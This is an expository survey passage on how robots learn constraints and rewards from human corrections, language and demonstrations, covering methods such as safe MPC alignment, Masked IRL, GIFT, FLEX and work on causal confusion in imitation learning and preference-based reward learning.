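A learner can cross candidate constraints off a list when there are only a few. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a continuous range of constraints. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The robot knows its task but not the constraint, and it uses only the direction of each correction.

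Suppose the mug's cheapest path runs high above the table, and the only unknown is how high the woman will allow it to go. The robot begins with a range of 20 to 60 cm and assumes a limit of 40 cm. It leaves a safety margin and carries the mug at 35 cm, and she pushes it down. The robot draws two conclusions:

- The limit is at most 40 cm. At 35 cm, the benefit of going higher exactly balances the risk of coming too close to a limit of 40 cm. With a higher limit the risk would be smaller, and she would have had no reason to push down.
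- The limit is above 35 cm, because the method assumes that people step in before the robot breaks the constraint.

The push has narrowed the range to between 35 and 40 cm, an eighth of its previous width. A harder push would have narrowed it by the same amount, but in Bajcsy and colleagues' method a harder push shifts the weights further.

The general method writes the constraint as *g_θ ≤ 0*, where *g_θ* is a sum of features with unknown weights *θ*. If *J* is the cost of the plan, *a* is the direction of the push and γ sets the size of the safety margin, the two conclusions become

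*a · ∇[J − γ log(−g_θ)] ≤ 0* and *g_θ < 0*,

both evaluated at the robot's current plan. Each condition is linear in the weights, so it removes everything on one side of a flat boundary. The robot always tries the weights at the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space. Xie and colleagues show that the next correction then removes at least 1/*r* of that space, where *r* is the number of weights (two or more). With five weights, ten corrections leave at most 11% of it.

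A cut is permanent, so no later push can undo a mistaken one. If the true limit was 30 cm and the woman reacted late, when the mug was already at 35 cm, the second conclusion wrongly rules out 30. This is a real risk, because the people who supervised the Q-OIL robot often took over only after it had lost progress. Xie and colleagues found that corrections in the wrong direction were the main cause of failure in their user studies. They suggest loosening each cut slightly or filtering out likely mistakes first.

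Even so, the method usually worked. Fifteen people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of trials in both games, with about 16 corrections per success. With a real arm that had to pour water into a sink as it moved, they succeeded in 84% of trials, with about seven corrections.

The method also signals when its starting range is wrong. If none of the weights in the range fits, the remaining space shrinks toward the edge of the range. In a simulation with the true weights outside the starting range, the robot stopped after seven corrections. Bobu and colleagues' method can respond to a single odd push, but it needs recordings of earlier pushes to identify one.

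What the drone learned depended heavily on where people had corrected it. All its targets were higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge, where most of the corrections happened. The learned constraint matched the top edge but not the bottom one. The drone could pass every trial with this constraint, but Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if a target is below the gate. A kitchen robot stopped three times at the same counter would have the same problem, however efficiently it learned from those stops.

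### When people step in

The timing of a push is evidence as well as its direction, because the person chose when to intervene. Wang and colleagues tested whether timing helps a robot work out what the person wants. They used data from their earlier study of robot competence and legibility, in which 120 people supervised an arm putting shapes into matching holes. The data contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. The arm followed prepared motions, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, but people believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for its successes.

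Wang and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would intervene. The network used seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether the arm was heading for the hole and how abruptly it changed direction. It predicted corrections better than a network that used only the efficiency of the path, which a noisily rational model would rely on here. Dropping the arm's distance to the hole from the inputs improved most of the predictions. People apparently paid less attention to how far the arm still had to go than to whether it was moving as they expected.

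They then used the timing of a correction to infer the person's target, by calculating how probable an intervention at that moment would be for each candidate. They combined this with where the person grasped the gripper and which way she first moved it. For corrections made before the last tenth of the path, the combination was more accurate than either timing or position alone. When they included corrections from the last tenth, the combination was less accurate than position alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the hole.

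Such early inference could help a robot interpret a push that changes two features. Suppose the mug's path first swings close to the woman and then rises. She is more likely to be correcting the mug's distance if she pushes during the swing, and its height if she waits until it rises. Wang and colleagues tested positions on a board, so this use has not been tested. It would also depend on people reacting promptly, and many of their participants waited until the arm had almost finished, by which point the mug would have been both too close and too high.

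## A robot arm corrected in words

The woman at the table can also speak. Her push changed both the mug's height and its distance from her, but with words she can single out one thing. If she shouts "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot learns that the laptop matters and why, but not how far the rule extends. She may want it to keep coffee away from this laptop, from all electronics, or only from the spot where the laptop is now.

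### One sentence and two rules

Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, study a smaller ambiguity of this kind. A simulated agent has to stack ten colored blocks in one tower without knowing the rules. When it goes wrong, a simulated teacher says, "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." Two rules fit this sentence:

- Red rule: every red block must stand on a blue block.
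- Blue rule: every blue block must have a red block on top of it.

The agent chooses between the red rule and the blue rule by assuming that a correction contradicts the action it corrects. If the agent has just put a red block on a green one and the teacher points at the tower, the teacher must mean the red rule, since that move doesn't directly break the blue rule. If the agent has put a yellow block on a blue one, the teacher must mean the blue rule. Pointing matters because a move can also break a rule indirectly, by using up blocks. If the red block placed on the green one was the last, a blue block still on the table can never get a red one on top. A teacher who means the blue rule then points at that blue block instead of the tower.

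The agent also has to learn the color words, because it receives only numbers for each block's shade. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the top block being red and 0.2 to the block beneath being blue, and the teacher points at the tower. The tower breaks the red rule if a red block is on one that isn't blue, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It breaks the blue rule if a block that isn't red is on a blue one, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The agent therefore gives the red rule a probability of 0.97, and assigns the same probability to the top block being red.

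In four planning problems with 50 towers each, this agent made fewer mistakes than one that used only the "no" and the pointing. On the simplest problem, it ended with the one correct rule, while the other agent ended with 25 rules about colors it couldn't name. The teacher never made a mistake, and the agent relied on that. *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021) extends the approach to teachers whose corrections may be unreliable.

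The teacher names the categories the rule is about, so the agent only has to work out which of them the rule constrains. The woman names one object, and carrying coffee over her laptop contradicts all three readings of what she said, so the same reasoning can't choose between them. The robot needs a prior, and several recent methods get one from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text.

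### Which measurements matter

A language model can help even before the question of electronics comes up. Suppose the woman guides the arm around her laptop, and the detour happens to bring the mug closer to her. The robot could conclude that she wants the mug far from the laptop or that she wants it near her. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines such demonstrations with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop."

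Their robot describes each moment with 19 numbers. Twelve give the position and rotation of its gripper, and the others give the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table. It learns as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form a mask.
2. The robot fits a reward to the demonstrations, using the noisily rational model.
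3. During training, it changes the irrelevant numbers at random and penalizes the reward for responding to the changes.

The quantity it minimizes for each demonstration is

*L + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(sⱼ) − r(s)|*,

where *L* measures how badly the reward explains the demonstration, *mⱼ* is the mark for number *j*, *sⱼ* is the state *s* with that number changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all 19 numbers and every state in the demonstration.

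In the example, both explanations fit the detour, so *L* doesn't distinguish between them. But the woman's position is irrelevant to the instruction. A reward for being far from the laptop stays the same when the robot changes her recorded position, so its penalty is zero. If a reward for being near her changes by 0.3 on average, its penalty is 3 for each state when λ is 10, the value Hwang and colleagues used in simulation. The robot therefore learns to avoid the laptop.

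If the robot deleted the numbers the mask marks as irrelevant, a mistaken mask would hide something that matters. With the penalty, strong evidence from demonstrations can still outweigh the mask. In simulation, deletion worked poorly when the language model supplied the masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. A comparison system that received the same instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match theirs. They also used the learned rewards to choose paths for a real arm and measured how far each path fell short of the best one available. The shortfall was 45% smaller with the language model's masks than without masks, and perfect masks would have made it 59% smaller.

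People often leave out half of an instruction, as when they say "Stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues give a language model the vague instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration swings wide of the laptop and the shortest path doesn't, the model can fill in "from the laptop". It can return more than one completion, and the right one was among its answers in 76.4% of cases. A single random guess would have been right in about 42%, because "Stay away" could refer to three things and an instruction such as "Table" could mean either near or far.

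Clarification improved the masks too. With vague instructions, only 53% of the numbers marked relevant were actually relevant. This rose to 71% after clarification and 79% with instructions that were clear from the start. But clarification made the model slightly more likely to miss relevant numbers. The test covered just six preferences, each about one object.

A mask marks which of the robot's existing measurements matter. It can mark the laptop as relevant and the woman's position as irrelevant, but none of these 19 measurements describes a phone. If she puts a phone on the table tomorrow, the robot needs some way to decide whether it should be treated like the laptop.

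### From a laptop to a phone

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the learned reward alone and relabel the new scene. A language model first compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary paths and describes the purpose behind the difference, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. When new objects appear, it matches each one to a familiar object with the same role or marks it as a distractor. The robot then scores the new scene as if the familiar objects were there:

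*new reward(path) = old reward(relabeled path)*.

If the phone counts as a laptop, the robot will keep coffee away from the phone without further training. A fork counts as a distractor, so the robot ignores it.

The person's purpose determines which objects are alike. Someone packing art supplies would group modeling clay with a paintbrush, even though a dish scrubber looks more like the brush and a toothbrush has a more similar name. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, Amin and colleagues tested whether the relabeled reward picked the path that the person would prefer. They compared it with alternatives that matched objects by appearance, by wording, or with a language model that hadn't inferred a purpose. The relabeled reward beat the best alternative by 7% in the two simpler tasks and by 20% in the two harder ones.

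Part of the generalizing comes from the language model's instructions, which are to name categories instead of objects. They include "avoid sharp objects near fruit" as an example of a better answer than one about scalpels and peaches. A model with these instructions can hardly conclude that the woman cares about one particular laptop. The experiment therefore tests whether the model picks a sensible category, but not whether it can tell when a category is too broad.

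Choosing the right category is hard. Amin and colleagues describe the coffee preference as protecting "water-sensitive objects" in one place and "water-sensitive electronics" in another. A library book belongs only to the broader category, so a robot with the narrower rule would carry coffee over it. They acknowledge that language models vary unpredictably in how abstract a purpose they infer, and their method doesn't estimate confidence in its inferences or abstain when confidence is low.

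### Adding, generalizing and masking

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that changes the robot's list of features whenever a person types a correction. Demonstrations then set the weights, so the words determine which features matter and the demonstrations determine how much. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

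1. ADD. The model judges whether the current features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
2. GENERALIZE. The model states the purpose of the correction in a sentence or two. It then checks each feature against that purpose and may replace it with a broader one, such as distance to anything electronic.
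3. MASK. The model considers each feature separately and removes those that the task doesn't need, such as distance to a bowl.

ADD comes before GENERALIZE, and MASK comes last, because any other order would need a second pass. If GENERALIZE came before ADD, the new laptop feature would stay narrow until another correction arrived. Putting MASK last means the model evaluates each feature in its final form.

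The researchers first tested FLEX on a grid of 81 squares. In one version, the robot had to keep away from a stove and a kettle, while a fridge made no difference. The correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The seven scenarios began with different features, so each needed a different combination of edits. A second version replaced the appliances with lava, a swamp and a harmless meadow. The table gives the average reward on a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best).

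| Edits needed | Only adds features (ALGAE) | Lists everything, then masks (MFE) | One request for a new list (USF) | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
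| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

All four methods used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the gap between the last two columns comes from dividing the job into steps. In separate trials of these steps, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one wrong edit.

Oddly, the same stove correction has different expected answers in two scenarios. The answer is "stove" when the robot only needs to add a feature, and "heat source" when it needs to add a feature and generalize. The person gives no hint of the difference, yet FLEX scored 1.00 in both. The broader rule presumably didn't lower the score where the narrower one was right, perhaps because no kettle was in the way. A score based on the path can't detect an overgeneralization that doesn't change the path.

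### A correct path under the wrong rule

A longer test followed a simulated arm through five scenes. In the coffee version, the person wanted to protect all electronics, and the researchers illustrate the sequence like this:

| Scene | Correction | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl." (a mistake) | Add nearness to the bowl |
| A laptop and the bowl | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add distance to the laptop |
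| The bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Remove the bowl |
| A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| The phone without the laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Widen the laptop feature to electronics |

In the fourth scene, the arm avoids the phone only because the phone is beside the laptop. The person sees nothing wrong, and the faulty rule shows only when somebody removes the laptop. The last scene therefore tests whether the rule generalizes.

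The researchers ran similar sequences with a lit candle near flammable things and a bowling ball near fragile ones. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept a high score in every scene, while the other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features. This was faster than in the illustrated sequence, where FLEX broadens the rule after the fifth correction. FLEX must usually have broadened the rule before anybody mentioned the second object, relying on the language model's prior.

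Twelve people then used FLEX and two of the alternatives, typing five corrections for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than MFE only for understanding their intent. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in ease of use. Participants watched a simulated arm because some of the alternatives produced erratic movements. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

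The researchers had chosen beforehand which preference these people would teach the robot, and they showed each person the path it would produce next to the robot's current one. People worded their corrections naturally, but everyone who did the same task was teaching the same preference.

### The robot's common sense and the owner's wishes

The kitchen robot that was stopped three times while holding a knife needed a prior that favored S, the rule about sharp objects near people. The stops couldn't provide that prior, but a language model can. In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026), Nathan Dennler, one of FLEX's researchers, explains that people have written online about dropping phones in water and spilling coffee on computers, so the models learn that liquids ruin devices. People also write about cutting themselves, so a language model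 would probably take "Careful with that knife!" to mean S.

This is a large practical gain, because most owners do want most of these things. But the experiments can't show how well the robot would learn from an owner who didn't. Coffee near electronics, flames near paper towels and bowling balls near wineglasses are dangers that a language model would predict, so the results show that its prior matches the answers the researchers chose. Suppose 90 of 100 people who complain about coffee near a laptop want to protect every device, and the other 10 care only about the laptop. A robot that always inferred a rule about every device would serve the 90 well and fail the same 10 every time, but it would get a perfect score in a study that gave everybody the majority's preference.

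A person's choice of words can be evidence against the usual interpretation. In the fourth scene, the person mentioned only the laptop, although the phone was in plain view. Somebody who cared about both could easily have said so, and a robot designed to treat corrections as teaching, like the pedagogic learner described earlier, might favor the interpretation that only the laptop mattered. That would have been wrong in this experiment, because the researchers had decided that all electronics mattered, but it might be right with a real owner.

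The FLEX researchers write that common-sense reasoning "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. Suppose the woman doesn't mind coffee near her old phone but wants it kept away from a wooden bowl that her grandmother carved. The robot can add distance to the bowl, but FLEX generalizes only through properties that someone has listed for each object. Its example scene lists the bowl as wooden, lightweight, round and dishware, and none of these properties applies only to her grandmother's carvings. If the robot generalizes from "dishware", it will also steer the coffee away from the saucer.

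The property lists also make the ordinary cases easier. In the same scene, the laptop is listed as rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone as lightweight, metal and electronic. A robot that generalized from laptops to metal objects instead of electronic ones would protect the phone just as well. Only an object with one property but not the other, such as a metal fork or a plastic keyboard, would reveal the mistake.

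FLEX also has no edit that makes a feature narrower. If the woman says she doesn't care about the phone, the robot could add a separate phone feature and learn a weight that cancels the phone's share of the penalty, but this would take new demonstrations. It could also remove the electronics feature, but that would remove the penalty for the laptop too. She may never notice the problem, because a needless detour around an old phone looks like ordinary caution.

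A newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes with the stove and the kettle, but it still couldn't know about the grandmother's bowl unless the woman mentioned it or the robot asked. Some robots also have difficulty with explicit preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) tests policies that turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Although the benchmark uses only preferences that people can put into words, the policies struggled with ones they hadn't trained on. Training on examples helped, but they still had difficulty applying a preference to new layouts and different tasks.

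Independent tests would also help. Masked IRL, GIFT and FLEX all come from Andreea Bobu's group at MIT and its collaborators, who designed most of the scenes and chose the preferences. An outside team could ask owners what they want before the robot sees anything, and include owners whose answers seem strange.

### A sentence for a robot that doesn't learn

In all of these methods, the robot has a reward that it can change. Many recent robots have no explicit reward or list of features, only a large trained policy like those in LIBERO-PeRM. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) study how much a single sentence can help such a robot without retraining.

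Kwon and colleagues first sorted the failures of two policies on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on. For about half of the instructions that failed, the policy misunderstood the task, for example by taking the middle bowl in the camera image when the person meant the middle bowl in the row on the table. It picked the wrong object in about a quarter and abandoned a later step in 5% to 7%. In the remaining 22% or 23%, it had the right target and plan but moved too far, too little or too weakly. They argue that their method can address only this last group.

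A person watches one failed attempt and writes something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds that small movement to whatever its policy does. In simulation, the corrections fixed 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. After the researchers moved a real arm's base, corrections raised its success rate at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30 in each of two conditions. It still failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would judge the size and timing of a correction.

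Even these corrections have a scope, because the robot repeats the same movement on later attempts at the task. That works if the policy keeps making the same mistake. In a task with a mug and a microwave, Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts. It fixed 5 of the 9 attempts that would have failed without it, but caused 8 of the other 41 to fail.

"Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" contains no direction, size or time, so this method can't use it. The woman could write "Move left more in 2 to 3 seconds" instead, and the mug would clear the laptop as long as the laptop stayed in place. The robot would then follow the narrowest of the three readings and avoid only that spot. Kwon and colleagues say that getting a policy to retain what a correction expresses and apply it elsewhere is an open problem.

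## An imitated driver and the brake light

Many robots that have no explicit reward learn their policy by copying people. In behavioral cloning, the simplest version, a network trains on recorded demonstrations to predict the person's action from the camera image. It learns whatever best predicts the actions, which may have little to do with the person's reasons for them.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second is trained on the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car can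 fail to brake for a pedestrian.

"Brake when someone is in the way" and "brake when the light is on" both fit the recordings almost perfectly. A learner that adopts the second rule shows causal confusion, which means relying on a cue that accompanied the right action in training but did not cause it.

### Six frames in a minute of driving

A hypothetical minute of driving shows why a learner might rely on the brake light. The camera takes ten frames a second. Three pedestrians step out, and the driver brakes for five seconds each time. The light lags the brake by one frame.

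| What the camera shows | Frames | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light off | 3 | Brakes |
| Pedestrian, light on | 147 | Brakes |
| No pedestrian, light on | 3 | Drives |
| No pedestrian, light off | 447 | Drives |

The light rule is right in 594 of the 600 frames, or 99%. The pedestrian rule would be right in all 600 if the network recognized every pedestrian, but people are harder to recognize than a lamp. If the network misjudges whether a pedestrian is present in 2% of frames, the pedestrian rule makes 12 errors and the light rule makes 6. Testing on more recordings of the same driver wouldn't expose the problem, because the light rule would be right 99% of the time there too. When the car drives itself, however, the light is off as the first pedestrian steps out, so the car doesn't brake and the light stays off.

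de Haan and colleagues created this situation deliberately in five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One version of each learner could see the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a small digit on the screen. The other version saw random noise in place of the number, or the plain screen. Both used the same kind of network and the same demonstrations, and both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly.

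Without the cue, the learner's reward approached the expert's with more demonstrations, but with the cue the learner needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the learner with the cue predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. Another team had found the same pattern in a realistic driving game, where an imitator given its own recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

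Statistics on the recordings don't reveal which cue is false. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two variables the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Once the previous state and action were known, all three variables added almost no information about the next action. A standard method for finding causes in recorded data would therefore have identified none of them as a cause.

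### A policy for every set of causes

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to learn all the candidate rules and then try them out. If an observation *X* has *n* variables, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A graph *G* is a list of *n* ones and zeros. One network covers all of them:

*π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)*,

where *X ⊙ G* is the observation with the variables outside the graph set to zero. During training, the algorithm draws a new graph at random for each example, so the network learns to predict the action from any subset of the variables. With a pedestrian and a light as the only variables, the car ends up with four policies, which use both, either one or neither.

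To choose among the policies, the algorithm intervenes:

1. It picks a graph, runs that graph's policy for one episode and records the total reward.
2. It fits a linear model that gives each variable a weight for how much including it raises the reward.
3. It picks the next graph, favoring variables with high weights, and repeats.
4. At the end, it keeps the most probable graph.

With the linear model, the algorithm doesn't have to try every graph, and 30 variables already give more than a billion. Alternatively, the algorithm can find the situations where its policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. One example would be a frame with a pedestrian and no light. These questions are generalization probes that the learner chooses itself.

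In MountainCar and Hopper, the algorithm found the true causes after tens of trial episodes. An alternative method, which trains a policy until its behavior is hard to tell from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper. DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 variables. Trial runs removed the harm done by the cue in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but asking the expert questions didn't help.

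The method works best when each variable stands for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar variables so that each mixed the cue with true causes, the method did worse, especially when it relied on questions to an expert. Trial runs also need someone or something to score them, and testing the light rule on a public road could kill a pedestrian.

### A policy that repeats itself

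Blacking out the dashboard doesn't always hide the previous action. A policy that sees several frames can infer that the car has been slowing down, and it needs those frames to estimate the speed of the traffic. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action predicts every moment of the recording correctly except when the light turns green and the driver sets off. If it drove the car, it would wait forever. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and expect it wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the recent observations reveal them.

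They tested for it with six simulated robots whose policies saw the joint positions in the last two frames, but not the velocities. For each robot, they measured how accurately its last nine actions predicted its next one. The cloned policies were more predictable than the expert in all six tasks. In Hopper, the error in predicting the clone's next action was about an eighth of the error for the expert. Clones that repeated themselves more, relative to the expert, tended to earn less reward, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started to move.

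Cloning from two frames still beat cloning from one in five of the six tasks, so the aim is to keep the extra frame's information about speed and discard the shortcut. Wen and colleagues train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to make those predictions fail. They also give the second network the current action, so that this training does not push the policy to discard information the two actions share. Together with a general limit on how much information the policy can use, this raised the average reward in a two-legged walking task from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The method needs nothing more from the expert, but the designer has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. It had not yet produced a significant improvement with camera images.

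### Confounding or feedback

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis and blame covariate shift. Covariate shift occurs when a learner's own actions take it into states that the expert rarely or never visited (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). Feedback makes the shift worse. A car that brakes by mistake now has "brake" as its previous action, so it brakes again.

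If a cloned policy makes such errors in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, its total error over *T* steps can reach *T*²ε in the worst case. An expert who answers questions about the situations the learner reaches can reduce this to about *T*ε. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the totals are 10 and 0.1.

De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes a useless cue occur with the expert's action. In their case against causal confusion, Spencer and colleagues find no true confounding in De Haan's experiments, because the learner can observe all the variables involved. With unlimited demonstrations that cover every situation, a sufficiently flexible network would copy the expert correctly. The invented minute of driving illustrates this, because it contains every combination of pedestrian and light, and the driver follows the pedestrian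 each time. The network would learn the light rule only if six frames were too few to matter or if it couldn't recognize pedestrians well enough. Spencer and colleagues name the same two causes, limited data and a limited model.

They also found that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly matched the expert on most of seven standard tasks. In Hopper, for example, it scored 3,258 points against the expert's 3,554. The largest gap in points was in Ant, a four-legged walker, where it scored 3,353 against 4,186. These scores are weak evidence about the brake light, since the standard tasks don't include a deliberately misleading cue, and Spencer and colleagues consider them too easy. They also repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments, which bear more directly on the question, and report that better optimization and different models gave reasonable results.

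More data with better coverage would help settle the dispute. Switching the light off in a recorded image wouldn't, because both sides accept that the policy relies on the cue and would expect it to stop braking. If the failure disappears as recordings of every combination accumulate, the learner was only short of data. If it persists with a flexible enough network, the recordings are missing something that influenced the driver. For example, she may be braking for a siren, which the camera can't record. The brake light then carries information about the siren that nothing else in the image does, and more recordings only strengthen the link. Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning would fail with a hidden cause like this, even with unlimited data.

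The question is thus whether the driver's rule can be identified from her driving, and De Haan and colleagues' results don't settle it. Some learners with the cue caught up when given many more demonstrations, which favors Spencer and colleagues' account. Others still hadn't caught up at the largest number of demonstrations tried, which fits either account.

The choice of remedy depends on the diagnosis. Spencer and colleagues run the learner in a simulator and weight each demonstrated situation by how much more often the learner visits it than the expert did. In the invented minute, a car that never brakes would have a pedestrian in view and its brake light off in 150 frames instead of 3, so each of those 3 frames gets a weight of 50. The light rule's errors then count as 150, while the pedestrian rule's still count as about 12. The weighting works only if the expert sometimes visited the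 crucial situations. Spencer and colleagues prove that it limits the build-up of errors, but their benchmarks left almost no room to show an improvement over plain cloning.

### Good rankings and bad behavior

The same problem can affect a learner that infers a reward from corrections. When someone pushes a robot's arm onto a new path, the robot can infer that the new path is better than the old one. A learner with many such comparisons can fit a reward using the noisily rational model, with the old and new paths as the two options.

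In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works in three simulated tasks. For each task, they took paths from an expert policy with varying amounts of random error and used a known reward to generate 52,326 comparisons between them. They then trained one policy on the reward learned from these comparisons and another on the known reward.

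| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the paths approached the mouth from the front, so "reduce the distance to the mouth" and "move further back" ranked those paths the same way. Both rules rank a spoon at the mouth above one 10 cm in front of it, but the second rule ranks a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth higher still. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head and even behind it.

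Instead of reaching for its target, the arm folded up and spun. Its observations included joint angles and speeds, which were irrelevant to the true reward but correlated slightly with it in the training paths. Such distractor features can do great harm even with small weights. As an invented example, suppose a learned reward is minus the distance to the target plus 0.05 times the joint speed. If speeds in the training paths stay below 2, the mistaken term adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes a ranking. But a robot that learns to spin at a speed of 100 gains 5 from that term, more than it could gain by reaching the target. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't reveal this problem, because those pairs don't contain fast spinning either.

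Under the learned reward, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the policy that reached the target scored 3.4, so poor optimization didn't cause the failure. Unlike potential shaping, this kind of reward misidentification ruins behavior even in the training environment.

Removing the distractors greatly improved the reaching task but didn't help with feeding, where the spoon's position mattered and the learned reward had used it wrongly. Hiding a relevant feature was worse. When the learner couldn't observe the food, the robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the learner could observe it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the remaining information was enough to perform the task but not to learn its goal. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for straying from the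 training data, but performance got even worse.

A computer generated all the comparisons, and the learner received them in one batch. A person who corrects a robot by hand has an advantage because the robot replans after each push. If the new plan sends the spoon behind her head, she can push again, which gives the robot a comparison in the region where its reward is wrong. Tien and colleagues also suggest collecting comparisons in rounds, though they explored this only briefly.

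### Hints, gaze and takeovers

Recent remedies get the missing information from people. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) have the teacher show the robot what matters. In their example, a robot learns to fetch a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. Suppose the bowl is always 20 cm to the cup's left. Then "go to the cup" and "go 20 cm to the right of the bowl" produce the same movement every time, and so does any average of the two. If the robot learns to weight the two rules equally and somebody moves the bowl 40 cm, it misses the cup by 20 cm. More demonstrations don't help unless somebody moves the bowl between them.

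With CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and describes the task aloud, for example "pick up the cup". Software blacks out the rest of the image, and the robot learns from what remains and from the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a red block only on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up a block from the middle, while five alternatives did so less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra scenes that gave the block's position without a demonstration, which may explain part of the difference. In a study with ten people, each had five minutes to teach a real arm with hints and five minutes without. Hints took time, so people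 gave about 9 demonstrations instead of 11. Dai and colleagues then trained the robot on seven minutes of pooled data from each condition. It brought a cup to a coffee machine in more than 77% of tests when trained with hints and about 40% when trained with plain cloning. Eight of the ten people had interacted with robots before, so complete beginners might give less useful hints.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) assume in *GABRIL* that people look at what they base their decisions on. They record the teacher's gaze with an eye tracker during the demonstrations, which takes no extra effort from the teacher. They then turn the gaze into a map of the image and penalize the network when its activity is concentrated elsewhere. The finished policy doesn't need the tracker.

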